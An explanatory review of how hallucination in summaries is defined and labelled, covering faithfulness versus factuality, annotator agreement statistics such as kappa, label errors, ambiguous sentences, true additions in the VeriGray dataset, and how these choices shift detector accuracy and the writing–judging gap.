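# What counts as an unfaithful summary, and how the answer changes measured detection accuracy and the gap between writing and judging

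## How summaries are labelled and detectors are scored

Automatic summarisation shortens a document while keeping its main content. Large language models (LLMs) now summarise news articles, meeting transcripts, research papers and passages retrieved by search systems. The summaries read fluently, but some include content that the document does not support. Researchers call such content a hallucination, and they call a summary without any "faithful" or, in some papers, "factually consistent".

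Testing for faithfulness takes a source document, a summary, and a label, normally assigned by people, that records whether the source supports the summary. Researchers count the summaries labelled unfaithful to estimate how often the writer (the model that produced the summaries) goes wrong. They also run a detector (a model or program that judges faithfulness) on the same summaries and count how often its verdicts match the labels. Both numbers depend on the labelling convention, the written or unwritten rules by which annotators mark a summary faithful or unfaithful.

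### Faithful and factual

A summary is faithful if the source supports everything in it, even if the source is wrong, and factual if everything in it is true, whether or not the source contains it.

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a detail that is true but unsupported. A BBC article covered Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. The journalist's one-sentence summary and one by an early GPT model both correctly placed the election in 2016, though the rest of the model's sentence was wrong. The article doesn't mention the year, but a reader who knew its publication date could have worked it out, since the outgoing mayor was due to step down "next year". Whether the year counts as unsupported therefore depends on whether the annotator treats the publication date as part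 of the source.

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains its definition of hallucination using a passage that contains the sentence "water has a smell". A summary that repeats this sentence is faithful, though false. If the summary instead has "water is odorless", which is true, *FaithBench* counts it as a hallucination.

The vocabulary varies between papers. *TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) uses "consistent", "grounded", "faithful" and "factual" interchangeably to mean supported by the source. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes faithfulness from factuality, as Maynez and colleagues do.

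Unfaithful content can contradict the source or add to it. Many papers call contradictions "intrinsic" hallucinations and additions "extrinsic" ones. Ji and colleagues illustrate contradiction with a summary that dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021, when the source gives 2019. In their example of an addition, the source reports that clinical trials of COVID-19 vaccines have started, and the summary adds that China has started them, which the source neither confirms nor rules out. Few people defend contradictions, but additions are more disputed because some are true and readers may welcome them. A strict convention counts disputed content as unfaithful, and a lenient one counts it as faithful.

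*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) states the two standards as rules for judging a text that has been split into separate claims. Under the faithfulness rule, the text fails if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. Under the factual-correctness rule, it fails only if a claim contradicts the reference or gives a false specific, such as a date, name or number. The rules give the same result for a correct answer on its own, a correct answer with a false detail attached, and a wrong answer, but a correct answer with a true detail that the reference lacks fails only the faithfulness rule.

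Valjakka and colleagues' experiment used question answering, with short reference answers in place of source documents. A human annotator had judged 499 of 900 answers factually correct. Given a faithfulness-style instruction, GPT-5.4 flagged 381 of those 499 as hallucinated. When the instruction spelled out the factual-correctness rule, it flagged 76. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 84 with the first instruction and 54 with the second. A short reference answer leaves out almost everything, so additions are far more common in this setting than against a full article, and a change as large as GPT-5.4's is unlikely with summaries. The difference between the two models is harder to dismiss, because they interpreted the same faithfulness-style instruction very differently. Valjakka and colleagues accept that faithfulness is often the right target for summaries, but they object to benchmarks that are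 meant to measure one standard and are labelled by the other.

### From text to label

The unit being judged varies across datasets and detectors. Maynez and colleagues had annotators mark spans of words. Honovich and colleagues describe other datasets that have a verdict for each sentence or a score from 1 to 5 for the whole summary. Some detectors work on single tokens (words or pieces of words). *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) describes one such detector, LettuceDetect.

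The choice matters because a longer summary has more chances to include an unfaithful sentence. If 5% of sentences are unfaithful, independently of their neighbours, then 14% of three-sentence summaries and 54% of fifteen-sentence summaries contain at least one. In the benchmarks that *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) examined, news summaries averaged about three sentences and summaries of government reports about fifteen.

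Detectors' results also depend on the unit of text they check. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) gave a whole article and a three-sentence summary to a model trained to recognise entailment, that is, whether one text follows from another. The model gave a probability of 0.91 that the summary followed from the article. When they compared the texts sentence by sentence, the last summary sentence scored no higher than 0.04 against any sentence of the article. Smaller units do not always help. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) found that the small detector AlignScore-large averaged 65% on separate claims and 58% on whole summaries over four datasets, but GPT-4o, with different prompts, did somewhat better on whole summaries.

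Annotation guidelines differ on how to treat inferences and outside knowledge. Maynez and colleagues did not count paraphrases, or anything a reader could infer from the document, as hallucinations. Honovich and colleagues allow only information in the source and exclude outside knowledge. These rules can conflict when an inference needs a little outside knowledge, as most do. Bao and colleagues tried to accommodate such cases with four labels: "consistent", "benign" (a clear hallucination, but one that world knowledge or reasoning supports and a reader would accept), "questionable" (people may differ) and "unwanted". Annotators still need judgement to label the odourless water example. World knowledge supports the sentence, which points to "benign", but the sentence also contradicts the passage, and the guidelines list contradictions under "unwanted", so the annotator has to decide whether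 a reader would mind.

The labels depend on who judges the summaries and how many judges there are. According to Laban and colleagues, the FactCC team labelled its dataset itself after crowdworkers agreed too little with one another. The Polytope dataset had one annotator per summary. Bao and colleagues used eleven annotators, most of them specialists, with two or three for each batch. The annotators first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in a second round. Researchers usually report agreement between annotators as a coefficient, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means full agreement.

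Judgements from several annotators, or about several sentences, must then be combined into one yes-or-no label. For their benchmark, Laban and colleagues labelled a summary in the SummEval dataset consistent only if every annotator gave it 5 out of 5. For the FRANK dataset they required only that a majority of annotators saw no error, so one dissenter is not enough to fail a summary. The usual rule for combining sentences is that one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. A summary with two supported sentences and one unsupported one therefore scores 0, although its sentences average 0.67. Zhang and colleagues found evidence that people who give one overall verdict often pass such a summary.

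Last, the detector's output also has to become a yes or no, and many detectors produce a score between 0 and 1. Vectara, a company that runs a public leaderboard of hallucination rates, counts any summary scoring below 0.5 on its own detector as a hallucination. Laban and colleagues instead picked a separate cut-off for each dataset, using data kept apart from the test. Changing the cut-off changes a detector's measured accuracy and, on a leaderboard, a writer's hallucination rate.

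### Balanced accuracy and macro F1

Tamber and colleagues supply counts for a worked example. Their detector, FaithJudge, shows an LLM nine annotated summaries of an article and asks it to judge a tenth. The summaries come from FaithBench, whose makers chose articles on which existing detectors disagreed. In this example, the LLM was o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025.

| Human label | Detector: unfaithful | Detector: faithful | Total |
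|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful | 322 | 74 | 396 |
| Faithful | 27 | 176 | 203 |

Plain accuracy is the share of all verdicts that match the labels: (322 + 176) / 599, or 83.1%.

Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on unfaithful summaries and its accuracy on faithful ones. The detector caught 322 of 396 unfaithful summaries (81.3%) and passed 176 of 203 faithful ones (86.7%), so its balanced accuracy is 84.0%. A detector that gives the same verdict every time scores 50%.

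Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the two classes, and each F1 score combines precision and recall. For unfaithful summaries, precision is the share of the detector's "unfaithful" verdicts that match the labels (322 of 349, or 92.3%), and recall is the share of unfaithful summaries that the detector caught (the 81.3% above). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 86.4%. The same calculation for the faithful class gives 77.7%, so macro F1 is 82.1%.

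Balanced accuracy and macro F1 are used because plain accuracy misleads when one class is rare. Laban and colleagues chose balanced accuracy because the share of faithful summaries ranged from about 6% to 91% across the six datasets they combined. Recent models make the imbalance worse because they produce fewer unfaithful summaries. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) reports an unfaithful generation rate of about 6% for GPT-5. If 60 of 1,000 summaries are unfaithful, a detector that passes all 1,000 has a plain accuracy of 94%, even though it misses every unfaithful summary. Its balanced accuracy is 50% and its macro F1 is 48%.

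On the same 1,000 summaries, a detector with FaithJudge's success rates would catch about 49 of the 60 unfaithful ones and wrongly flag about 125 of the other 940. Its plain accuracy would be 86%, lower than that of the detector that flags nothing. Its balanced accuracy would still be about 84%, because that measure ignores how common each class is. Macro F1 would fall from 82% to 67%, since most of the warnings would now be false alarms. Macro F1 scores are therefore hard to compare between datasets with different shares of unfaithful summaries. Balanced accuracy is easier to compare if the detector's two success rates hold on the new material, but that is doubtful when the first dataset was designed to be hard.

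Neither measure corrects for doubtful labels. The version of FaithBench that Tamber and colleagues used has 750 summaries, but the table above covers 599 because they left out the 151 that annotators had labelled benign or questionable.

### The gap between writing and judging

The writing–judging gap is how much better a model is at judging summaries than at writing faithful ones, on some stated measure. If judging is easier, a model's verdicts can help supervise what models write, for instance by filtering training data or picking the best of several drafts. Otherwise, the model judging a summary is likely to miss the same errors that the writer made.

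In 2020, Maynez and colleagues trained a classifier on human faithfulness labels and used it to choose among summaries by four systems. Of the summaries it chose, 31.7% were faithful, compared with 26.9% for the best single system. The classifier and the summarizers were separate models, so the result suggests that judging can help select faithful summaries but leaves open whether any one model judges better than it writes.

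Relabelling summaries can change the measured gap between judging and writing, even if the detector and the summaries stay the same. Suppose that annotators reread the FaithBench summaries and changed 20 of the 74 that the detector missed from unfaithful to faithful, because they now accepted a detail that they had first rejected. The detector's balanced accuracy would rise from 84.0% to 86.8%. The share of unfaithful summaries in the table would fall from 66.1% to 62.8%, so the writers would look better too. Whether the gap widened or narrowed would depend on which summaries were relabelled and how the gap was measured.

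## How often annotators disagree, and why

The example above changed 20 of 396 labels, and real revisions can be larger. After a first round of annotation, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (*STORYSUMM*, 2024) checked 96 summaries in two further ways and changed 25 of them from faithful to unfaithful. The three annotators in the first round had agreed almost perfectly.

An agreement coefficient shows whether annotators gave the same answers, but those answers can still be wrong. The coefficient also depends on how common unfaithful summaries are.

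### Cohen's kappa

Two annotators who guessed at random would still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, the usual coefficient for two annotators, discounts that share:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two annotators would agree if each kept their own rate of "unfaithful" verdicts but assigned verdicts at random. Kappa is negative if they agree less often than that.

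Suppose that two annotators agree on 90 of 100 summaries.

| | Each marks 10 unfaithful | Each marks 50 unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Both mark unfaithful | 5 | 45 |
| Only the first marks unfaithful | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second marks unfaithful | 5 | 5 |
| Both mark faithful | 85 | 45 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 82% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

If two annotators agree on 90 of 100 summaries, their kappa depends on how many they mark unfaithful. If each marks 10, they would agree by chance on "unfaithful" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and on "faithful" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), or 82% in total. Their actual agreement is 8 points above chance out of a possible 18, so kappa is 0.44. If each marks 50, chance agreement is 50%, and their actual agreement is 40 points above that out of a possible 50, so kappa is 0.80.

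So the same raw agreement can look poor or good, but the lower figure does reflect a real weakness. When each annotator marks 10 summaries as unfaithful, they mark 15 different summaries between them and agree on only 5 of those. When each marks 50, they agree on 45 of 55. The first case leaves it much less settled which summaries are unfaithful.

Kappa also tends to fall as writers improve, even if the annotators are as careful as before. For example, two annotators might each catch 80% of unfaithful summaries and wrongly flag 5% of faithful ones, with independent mistakes. If half of the summaries are unfaithful, the annotators agree on 79% of all the summaries and kappa is 0.58. If only 5% are unfaithful, raw agreement rises to 89% but kappa drops to 0.33. Annotators may therefore be equally good even if kappa is lower on a recent model's summaries than on summaries from 2019.

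Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to three or more annotators, and Krippendorff's alpha also allows for missing judgements. With two labels, class balance affects both much as it affects Cohen's kappa. Papers often call values between 0.2 and 0.4 "fair", those between 0.4 and 0.6 "moderate" and those above 0.8 "almost perfect", but these terms are not adjusted for how rare unfaithful items were.

### Agreement in published datasets

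Kryściński, McCann and colleagues labelled the FactCC data themselves. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019), they justified this by citing an earlier result that agreement between annotators (kappa) reached 0.75 only with 12 annotations per example.

For *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) had two people from their own lab label 140 sentences from 50 summaries and merge their answers into a standard. Fourteen crowdworkers labelled the same sentences, and a statistical model combined their labels, giving more weight to reliable workers. Kappa between the pooled crowd and the lab standard levelled off at 0.74 with nine workers. This figure measures how closely a pooled crowd matches two experts, not how often any two crowdworkers agreed.

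If the workers' disagreements had been random slips, adding workers should have kept cancelling them out. Since the curve flattened well short of 1, the crowd and the lab probably differed systematically. Most workers may have overlooked the same errors or applied a different standard from the lab's. The lab's labels may also have contained mistakes, which adding workers could not fix.

Some early disagreement came from garbled output. In a pilot for *FEQA* (2020), workers could not agree whether a sentence beginning "Chelsea beat Chelsea 5-3" was faithful, so the researchers redesigned the task to ask first whether a sentence made sense. Current models rarely write such sentences.

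Later projects screened their annotators and used more fluent summaries. Liu, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback*, built the DeFacto dataset from news summaries by PEGASUS, a 2020 summarization model, using crowdworkers who had passed a test. Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues (2024), in *TOFUEVAL*, employed professional linguists to check LLM summaries of broadcast interviews and city council meetings. Subbiah and colleagues used short stories from Reddit, summarized by six GPT and Claude models of the time.

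| Study | Material | Judges | Unit | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 100 news summaries | Three crowdworkers per summary | Whole summary | Any error 0.53, additions 0.56, misread source content 0.19 (alpha) |
| Tang and colleagues | Interview summaries | Two linguists, on a subset | Sentence | 0.42 (Cohen's kappa) |
| Tang and colleagues | Council meeting summaries | Two linguists, on a subset | Sentence | 0.34 (Cohen's kappa) |
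| Subbiah and colleagues | 96 story summaries | Three freelancers | Sentence | 0.85 (Fleiss's kappa) |
| Subbiah and colleagues | The same summaries | Three of the researchers, before discussion | Whole summary | 0.27 (Fleiss's kappa) |
| Subbiah and colleagues | The same summaries | Three freelancers who saw errors suggested by GPT-4 | Whole summary | 0.23 (Fleiss's kappa) |

Class balance explains much of DeFacto's low alpha of 0.19 for misreadings. About 59% of all summaries in the dataset contained an addition, and 22% contained an error that came from misreading the article. If the 100 summaries in the agreement test had the same shares, pairs of annotators agreed about additions on roughly 78% of summaries and about misreadings on roughly 72%. If misreadings had been as common as additions, 72% agreement would have given an alpha of about 0.43.

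A difference still remains, and the two tasks do differ in difficulty. An annotator identifies an addition by looking for a detail in the article and not finding it. A misreading wrongly connects people and events that are in the article, so an annotator checking quickly will find all the right words. Annotators may also have agreed that a summary contained an error but categorized it differently.

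Tang and colleagues' figures imply that the linguists disagreed often, even after allowing for class balance. If each linguist flagged about a fifth of the interview sentences, close to the share in the finished dataset, a kappa of 0.42 means they agreed on about 81% of sentences. The summaries averaged just under three sentences, so if the disagreements were independent, roughly four summaries in ten would have contained at least one disputed sentence.

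The unit of judgement probably accounts for part of the spread in the table. Subbiah and colleagues think their second and third groups agreed less because they judged whole summaries instead of sentences. *LongEval* (2023) similarly reports that annotators of long summaries agreed more when they judged short spans than when they rated a whole summary on a five-point scale. But in Subbiah and colleagues' story study, the annotators and instructions changed along with the unit, so the comparison can't isolate the unit's effect.

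Published agreement figures probably overstate how well annotators agree in general. Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, surveyed 64 human evaluations of hallucination from 2019 to 2024, about half of them on summarization. The papers reported no agreement figure for 27 of these. Schmidtová and colleagues classed agreement as high in 20 of the other 37, medium in 15 and low in 2. They suspect that researchers who found poor agreement left it out, since reviewers may hold a low figure against a paper.

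### Label errors

A label error is a label that is wrong under the rule the annotator was meant to apply. The story summaries are the clearest evidence, because their first set of labels had a kappa of 0.85 and most projects would have stopped there.

In one story, the narrator asks a woman to be his valentine and reports that "her heart was mine". He then stabs her and carves out her heart. The summary describes a protagonist "who dreams of finding love on Valentine's Day". The first annotators accepted this sentence as faithful, although the mistake is obvious once someone points to the ending.

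Subbiah and colleagues suspected that there were more such cases, so they collected two further sets of labels. For the first, three of the researchers judged each summary and then discussed their differences. Before the discussion, all three agreed on only 46% of the summaries. Afterward, they flagged 19 summaries that the original freelancers had passed and passed 11 that the freelancers had flagged. For the second, GPT-4 listed possible inconsistencies, and three new freelancers accepted or rejected each one before judging the summary. Cohen's kappa with the original labels was 0.36 for the researchers and 0.20 for the freelancers who used GPT-4's lists.

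The lists helped people find errors but also led them to accept false ones. In one story, the narrator complains that the curse on her father has fallen on her too. The summary called her a victim of the curse, GPT-4 listed this as an inconsistency, and the freelancers agreed. The researchers reviewed all the labels from this set by hand, and their figures imply that they rejected about 15 of the flagged summaries.

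Merging the three sets cut the share of faithful summaries from 63.5% to 37.5%. The original annotators had found 35 of the 60 summaries labeled unfaithful after the merge.

Some of the 25 changes correct plain mistakes. In one summary, a man rejects and insults the heroine, but in the story his husband delivers the insult. Other changes are debatable. In a story told from a dog's point of view, the dog concludes that his name is Tomorrow because a girl keeps telling him "I'll see you tomorrow". A summary introduces him as "a small terrier named Tomorrow". This is an error under the merged labels, but a reader could defend it as the story's own conceit. Subbiah and colleagues also counted a summary as unfaithful if either the original freelancers or the researchers had flagged it, so the merged set includes the 11 that the researchers had discussed and accepted as faithful. The 25 changes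 are better read as an upper estimate of the mistakes in the first round.

The errors affect how automatic detectors compare with human judges. The best automatic method that Subbiah and colleagues tried used GPT-4 to check a summary one claim at a time. Against the original labels, its balanced accuracy was 67.1%, close to the researchers' 68.7%. Against the merged labels, it scored 65.3% and the researchers scored 85.8%. The second comparison favours the researchers because every summary they flagged was automatically labelled unfaithful, but the first hid a real gap by marking them wrong when they caught errors that others had missed.

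Carelessness can also produce high raw agreement, because people who approve nearly everything rarely contradict one another. In a preliminary test, Subbiah and colleagues asked four workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork platform, and four freelancers from Upwork to judge the same summaries. Each group passed a summary if at least three of its four members approved it. The Mechanical Turk workers passed 97% of the summaries and the freelancers 64%, while the researchers themselves passed 45%.

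Tang and colleagues found mistakes in the opposite direction. Their linguists wrote a short explanation for every sentence they flagged as inconsistent with the source. These explanations showed that most of the disagreement came from annotators flagging sentences because the summary was incomplete or the sentence did not address the requested topic, which the guidelines treated as separate faults. The researchers removed these flags. Their review could only change "unfaithful" labels to "faithful" ones, so any error the annotators had overlooked stayed in the dataset.

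### Sentences with more than one reading

Two careful annotators can also disagree because a sentence has two meanings. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a news summary in which Angela Merkel speaks "after US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". This could mean that she spoke after Brexit and after Trump's comments on climate change, which the article supports, or that Trump had also commented on Brexit, which the article does not report.

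Koupaee and colleagues call a summary ambiguous if, given the source, a reader can correctly interpret it in several ways that lead to different verdicts on faithfulness. They sort the causes of ambiguity into 16 types. The examples below are shortened from the ones they gave their annotators.

| Type | Source | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | A street festival will take place on 2 and 3 February | Some streets will close on those days |
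| Common-sense inference | A festival expects over 50,000 visitors downtown | It will boost local business |
| Value-based inference | A chief executive mocks a rival's phone on stage | Many saw his conduct as unprofessional |
| Other implicit reasoning | A company forecasts 15% growth and its shares rise 2% | Investors remain cautious |
| Generalisation | Golden and labrador retrievers were the most popular dogs | Retriever breeds were the most popular |
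| Specialisation | A council funds playground equipment | It funds swings and slides |
| Paraphrase | New vehicles must be zero-emission models | New cars must be free from exhaust emissions |
| Structural ambiguity | A university issues laboratory safety rules and, separately, opens online course registration | It introduced safety rules and online registration for biology courses |
| Lexical ambiguity | Restaurants must show calories on menus | Eateries must "post" calorie counts (on the wall or online) |
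| Vagueness | 150 minutes of weekly exercise went with a 37% lower diabetes risk | Being active may have health benefits |
| Non-assertion | A council passes a zoning law | Will the law really solve the housing crisis? |
| Other meaning problem | Economic growth slows from 2.8% to 1.2% | The economy is in choppy waters |
| Decontextualisation | An expert describes a hypothetical worst-case cyberattack | An expert warned that millions could lose power |
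| Conflation | A council raises library funding and postpones a decision on longer park hours | It extended library hours |
| Other context problem | A report notes a parking shortage and, elsewhere, plans for a garage | The city is building the garage because of the shortage |
| Other | An all-red canvas sells for $3 million | A simplistic artwork fetched an outrageous price |

Professional linguists applied this scheme to 770 sentences from Tang and colleagues' council meeting summaries. They marked 131, or 17%, as ambiguous. Deductions, common-sense inferences and conflations were the most frequent types, while structural and lexical ambiguity were much rarer.

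Many of the examples do not meet Koupaee and colleagues' definition. The council did not extend library hours on any reading, so that summary is wrong. The swings and slides are an ordinary unsupported detail. The mismatch probably arose because the instructions asked the linguists about "evaluability", meaning how easily someone could check the sentence against the source. A sentence can be hard to check and still have only one meaning and one correct label.

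The measured rate of ambiguity therefore depends heavily on the definition. The detailed breakdown lists 16 cases of structural or lexical ambiguity, which would be about 2% of the 770 sentences. That share is approximate because the breakdown has 155 entries for 131 sentences. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* uses a narrower definition, counting a sentence as ambiguous only if different readings lead to different labels. It puts the roughly 9% of sentences that need outside knowledge in a separate class, where most of Koupaee and colleagues' common-sense inferences would belong.

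The linguists also found it hard to agree on which cases were ambiguous. Before two experts settled the disputed cases, kappa for "ambiguous or not" was about 0.40, little better than the 0.34 that Tang and colleagues report for faithfulness on the same kind of material. Afterward it was about 0.73, but because the experts had already resolved the disagreements, this figure is a poor guide to how well a new pair of annotators would agree.

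Koupaee and colleagues then removed the 131 sentences and rescored several detectors built on Llama 3, an open-weight model from 2024. One detector used a single prompt to get a verdict. In another, four copies of the model started from assigned positions, two for "faithful" and two for "unfaithful", and exchanged arguments for up to three rounds. Agreement with the human labels rose in every setup, slightly more for the debating version, and both false alarms and missed errors became less frequent.

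Koupaee and colleagues conclude that ambiguity is a major reason why detectors and people disagree. Their result is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the linguists had picked out sentences that were hard to check, and removing hard sentences raises almost any detector's score. A fairer test would separately remove 131 sentences that are hard for another reason, such as evidence scattered across a long transcript, and compare the two gains.

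### Differing standards

Annotators can also agree on what a sentence means, read the source correctly, and still disagree about whether a summary may contain such a statement. The election year in the Zac Goldsmith summary is an example.

Whether such a disagreement counts as a label error depends on what the guidelines cover. The linguists who flagged incomplete summaries broke a rule, because they had been instructed to treat completeness separately. If their instructions hadn't mentioned completeness, the same verdicts would have reflected a stricter standard rather than mistakes.

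Instructions often have such gaps. In Schmidtová and colleagues' survey, the papers gave no definition of hallucination for 5 of the 64 evaluations. They did not provide the guidelines for 18, and the guidelines included examples in only 6 cases. In 11 papers, the survey team could not tell what the annotators had checked the text against. Under one definition, a text received the best score for "no stuff that is not factual", which leaves open whether adding true information is acceptable. The survey covered papers that use the word "hallucination" or "confabulation", so it may have missed work that uses only the term "factual consistency".

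A clear rule seems to help annotators agree. Standards differ most over additions, yet in DeFacto additions had the highest agreement of the three measures, because Liu and colleagues had defined any information the article does not support as an error. In their worked example, an article discusses a disputed scene of an iguana chased by snakes in a programme presented by David Attenborough. The summary names the programme as *Planet Earth II*, and the annotator deletes the title because the article does not give it.

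Tang and colleagues' rule was more permissive, since they did not count common-sense knowledge as an error. Annotators could follow either rule consistently, so two datasets could each report good agreement while giving opposite labels to the same sentence. Agreement within a dataset therefore doesn't show whether its standard differs from those of other datasets, which matters when researchers pool several into one benchmark.

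### Inferring ambiguity from low agreement

Researchers sometimes treat low agreement between annotators as a sign that the texts are unclear. Schmidtová and colleagues reasonably argue that low agreement need not mean poor annotation, since it may reflect ambiguity, unstated assumptions or difficult items. But concluding that a text is really ambiguous from a low agreement coefficient requires several further premises, any of which could be false.

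The coefficient is low when annotators disagree often, but when errors are rare, it can be low even if they seldom disagree, as in the example where a kappa of 0.44 went with 90% agreement. If a paper reports the coefficient without the share of unfaithful labels, readers can't tell whether a low value reflects frequent disagreement or rare errors.

Researchers also have to recheck disagreements before treating them as differences over meaning. Most of those that Tang and colleagues re-examined did not hold up, although their linguists had gone through a practice session, pilot rounds and individual feedback. Good quality control makes mistakes less likely, but the remaining disagreements may still be mistakes.

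The annotators must also have applied the same standard. If one accepts common-sense inferences and the other does not, they will disagree about the festival that boosts local business, even though both know what the sentence means. Counting that disagreement as ambiguity hides a question the researchers could have settled in the guidelines.

Finally, the sentence must have at least two plausible readings that lead to different labels. To find such sentences, Koupaee and colleagues had Llama 3 judge 41 times whether a summary was faithful, and classed the summary as ambiguous if the answers split almost evenly. This method had a balanced accuracy of 52% in identifying the sentences that the linguists had marked as ambiguous, when guessing would give 50%. When the model instead received the arguments from the debates and the list of ambiguity types, it reached 71.4%. One model's repeated answers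 are not the same as disagreement between people, and the linguists' labels were uncertain. Still, in this test a split vote barely helped to find ambiguous sentences, and the reasons behind the votes were more informative.

High agreement can also be misleading, because every annotator may have settled on the same reading and overlooked the other, as seems to have happened with the valentine story.

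Better evidence would come from tests aimed at each cause. For label errors, researchers can show annotators the passage that seems to contradict their verdict and see whether they withdraw it. This test can mislead, because people in the experiment with GPT-4's lists also accepted bad objections. A careful version would include some objections known to be false and count how often annotators accept them.

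Researchers could identify ambiguous sentences by asking annotators to restate each one in their own words before judging it. If a sentence is ambiguous, the restatements should differ in meaning, and each annotator's label should match their restatement. Researchers could also rewrite the sentence to allow only one reading. If annotators agree about "after Brexit, and after Trump's comments on climate change" but not about the original, the wording caused the disagreement.

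Testing the effect of standards requires the opposite experiment, keeping the sentences the same and changing the rule. Valjakka and colleagues did this with models by changing the instruction and keeping the answers. With human annotators, it would also help to have each person label the same sentences again some weeks later. Someone who objects to every inference will probably do so again, but a careless slip is unlikely to recur on the same sentence.

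## True statements that the source does not contain

A rule about additions has to cover added information that is true. According to one news summary, the golfer Jack Nicklaus has won the Masters Tournament six times. The source article mentions only that he wore a green jacket in 1963 and collected his sixth in 1986. Masters champions receive a green jacket, so the summary is correct, but only a reader who knows the custom can tell.

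### A formal definition

*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* uses this example to introduce VeriGray, a dataset with a separate class for true additions. Call the source document D, the summary sentence s, and world knowledge E. A document entails a sentence if the sentence must be true whenever everything in the document is true. The sentence is a true addition ("Out-Dependent" in VeriGray) if:

- D does not entail s (D ⊭ s), and
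- D and E together entail s (D ∪ E ⊨ s).

A fabrication fails the second condition too. A contradiction is a sentence that must be false if D is true. VeriGray has seven classes.

| Class | Condition | Shortened example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | D entails s and contains an equivalent of each fact in it | Officials opened a jet's black box in Moscow on Friday, as the article reports |
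| Implicitly supported | D entails s without stating it | Eugene is not the first city to get the athletics championships without bidding (the article mentions that Osaka did too) |
| Out-Dependent | Only D and E together entail s | Nicklaus won six Masters |
| Fabricated | D and E together do not entail s, and D does not contradict it | A golfer tied a record with his two holes-in-one (the record was for all five that day) |
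| Contradicting | D entails that s is false | Conor McGregor is defending a title (his opponent is) |
| Ambiguous | Different readings of s or D fall into different classes | A factory moved "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007" (the year may date the protests or the move) |
| No-Fact | s states no fact | An offer to tell the reader more |

The definition assumes that D and E never conflict. The FaithBench passage that contains "water has a smell" breaks this assumption. In classical logic, contradictory premises entail every sentence, so any sentence would meet the second condition. Annotators therefore need to check for contradictions with the source first.

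The definition also does not require s to be related to D. "Paris is the capital of France" would qualify as a true addition to the golf summary, because E alone entails it. The Masters sentence needs both the article's count of jackets and the custom, so unlike the Paris sentence, it interprets the source.

It is harder to separate knowledge of the world from knowledge of language. VeriGray excludes knowledge of language from E, reasonably, because nobody can read a document without it. Its annotators treated the meaning of the green jacket as world knowledge and cited the Wikipedia page on Augusta National, the club that hosts the Masters. But to a golf fan, "wearing the green jacket" is another way of saying "winning the Masters". If the phrase counts as vocabulary, the article entails the six wins and the summary is faithful.

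A date supplied from memory is a clearer case. One VeriGray source describes a Booker Prize shortlist in the prize's 46th year, and the summary calls it the 2014 shortlist. Working out the year requires knowing that the prize began in 1969, which is a historical fact rather than part of a word's meaning. VeriGray's annotators marked the sentence Out-Dependent, although the FaithBench annotators had all marked it consistent.

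### How VeriGray's annotators applied the definition

An annotator first decides whether a sentence states a fact, and then whether the document supports it. If the document alone is not enough, the annotator looks for outside sources that, combined with the document, support the sentence. Sentences that still lack support are fabricated or contradict the source. If a sentence has several readings, the annotator repeats the procedure for each one.

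Two graduate students with publications on trustworthy AI labeled the sentences, after training and a quiz on difficult cases. Software highlighted passages of the document likely to be relevant. To mark a sentence Out-Dependent, an annotator had to cite a reliable web page, and to mark it unfaithful, they had to give evidence from the document and explain their reasoning. The other annotator then reviewed the label.

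Next, five LLMs judged the sentences, and the annotators rechecked any label that a model disagreed with. This check skipped sentences already marked Out-Dependent or ambiguous, so it could catch a true addition that the annotators had labeled as supported, but not a supported sentence that they had wrongly labeled as an addition.

The dataset has 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries. In the December 2025 revision, 74% of the sentences are faithful, 15% unfaithful and 9% Out-Dependent. In an earlier version, before the annotators corrected some labels, the shares were 76%, 14% and 8%. The documents come from FaithBench, whose makers chose difficult material, so the shares may differ for ordinary articles.

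True additions seem to matter more for stronger writers. In the earlier version of the data, 15% of the sentences by GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, were Out-Dependent or ambiguous, which tied for the highest share of any model. Fewer than 1% of all sentences were ambiguous, so nearly all of that 15% were probably true additions. GPT-5 was instructed to use only the passage, but with an unfaithful rate of about 6%, it probably made about two true additions for every error.

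### How often additions were true in earlier systems

Older summarisers had a much worse record. Maynez and colleagues had three annotators examine four systems' summaries of 500 BBC articles. For the best system, BERTS2S, 73.1% of the one-sentence summaries contained something the article did not support. Annotators then checked the unsupported summaries against Wikipedia and Google, and all three judged the summary true in only about one in nine of BERTS2S's cases. Maynez and colleagues concluded that over 90% of additions were wrong.

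They nevertheless argued that a summary may draw on background knowledge if the result is better and still true. One reason was that 76.9% of the journalists' own summaries also contained unsupported content. Much of this results from how the XSum dataset was built. Its makers used each article's introductory sentence as the summary and the rest as the source, so a first name or year that appears only in the introduction looks like an addition. Models trained on such pairs learn to supply details that the source does not contain.

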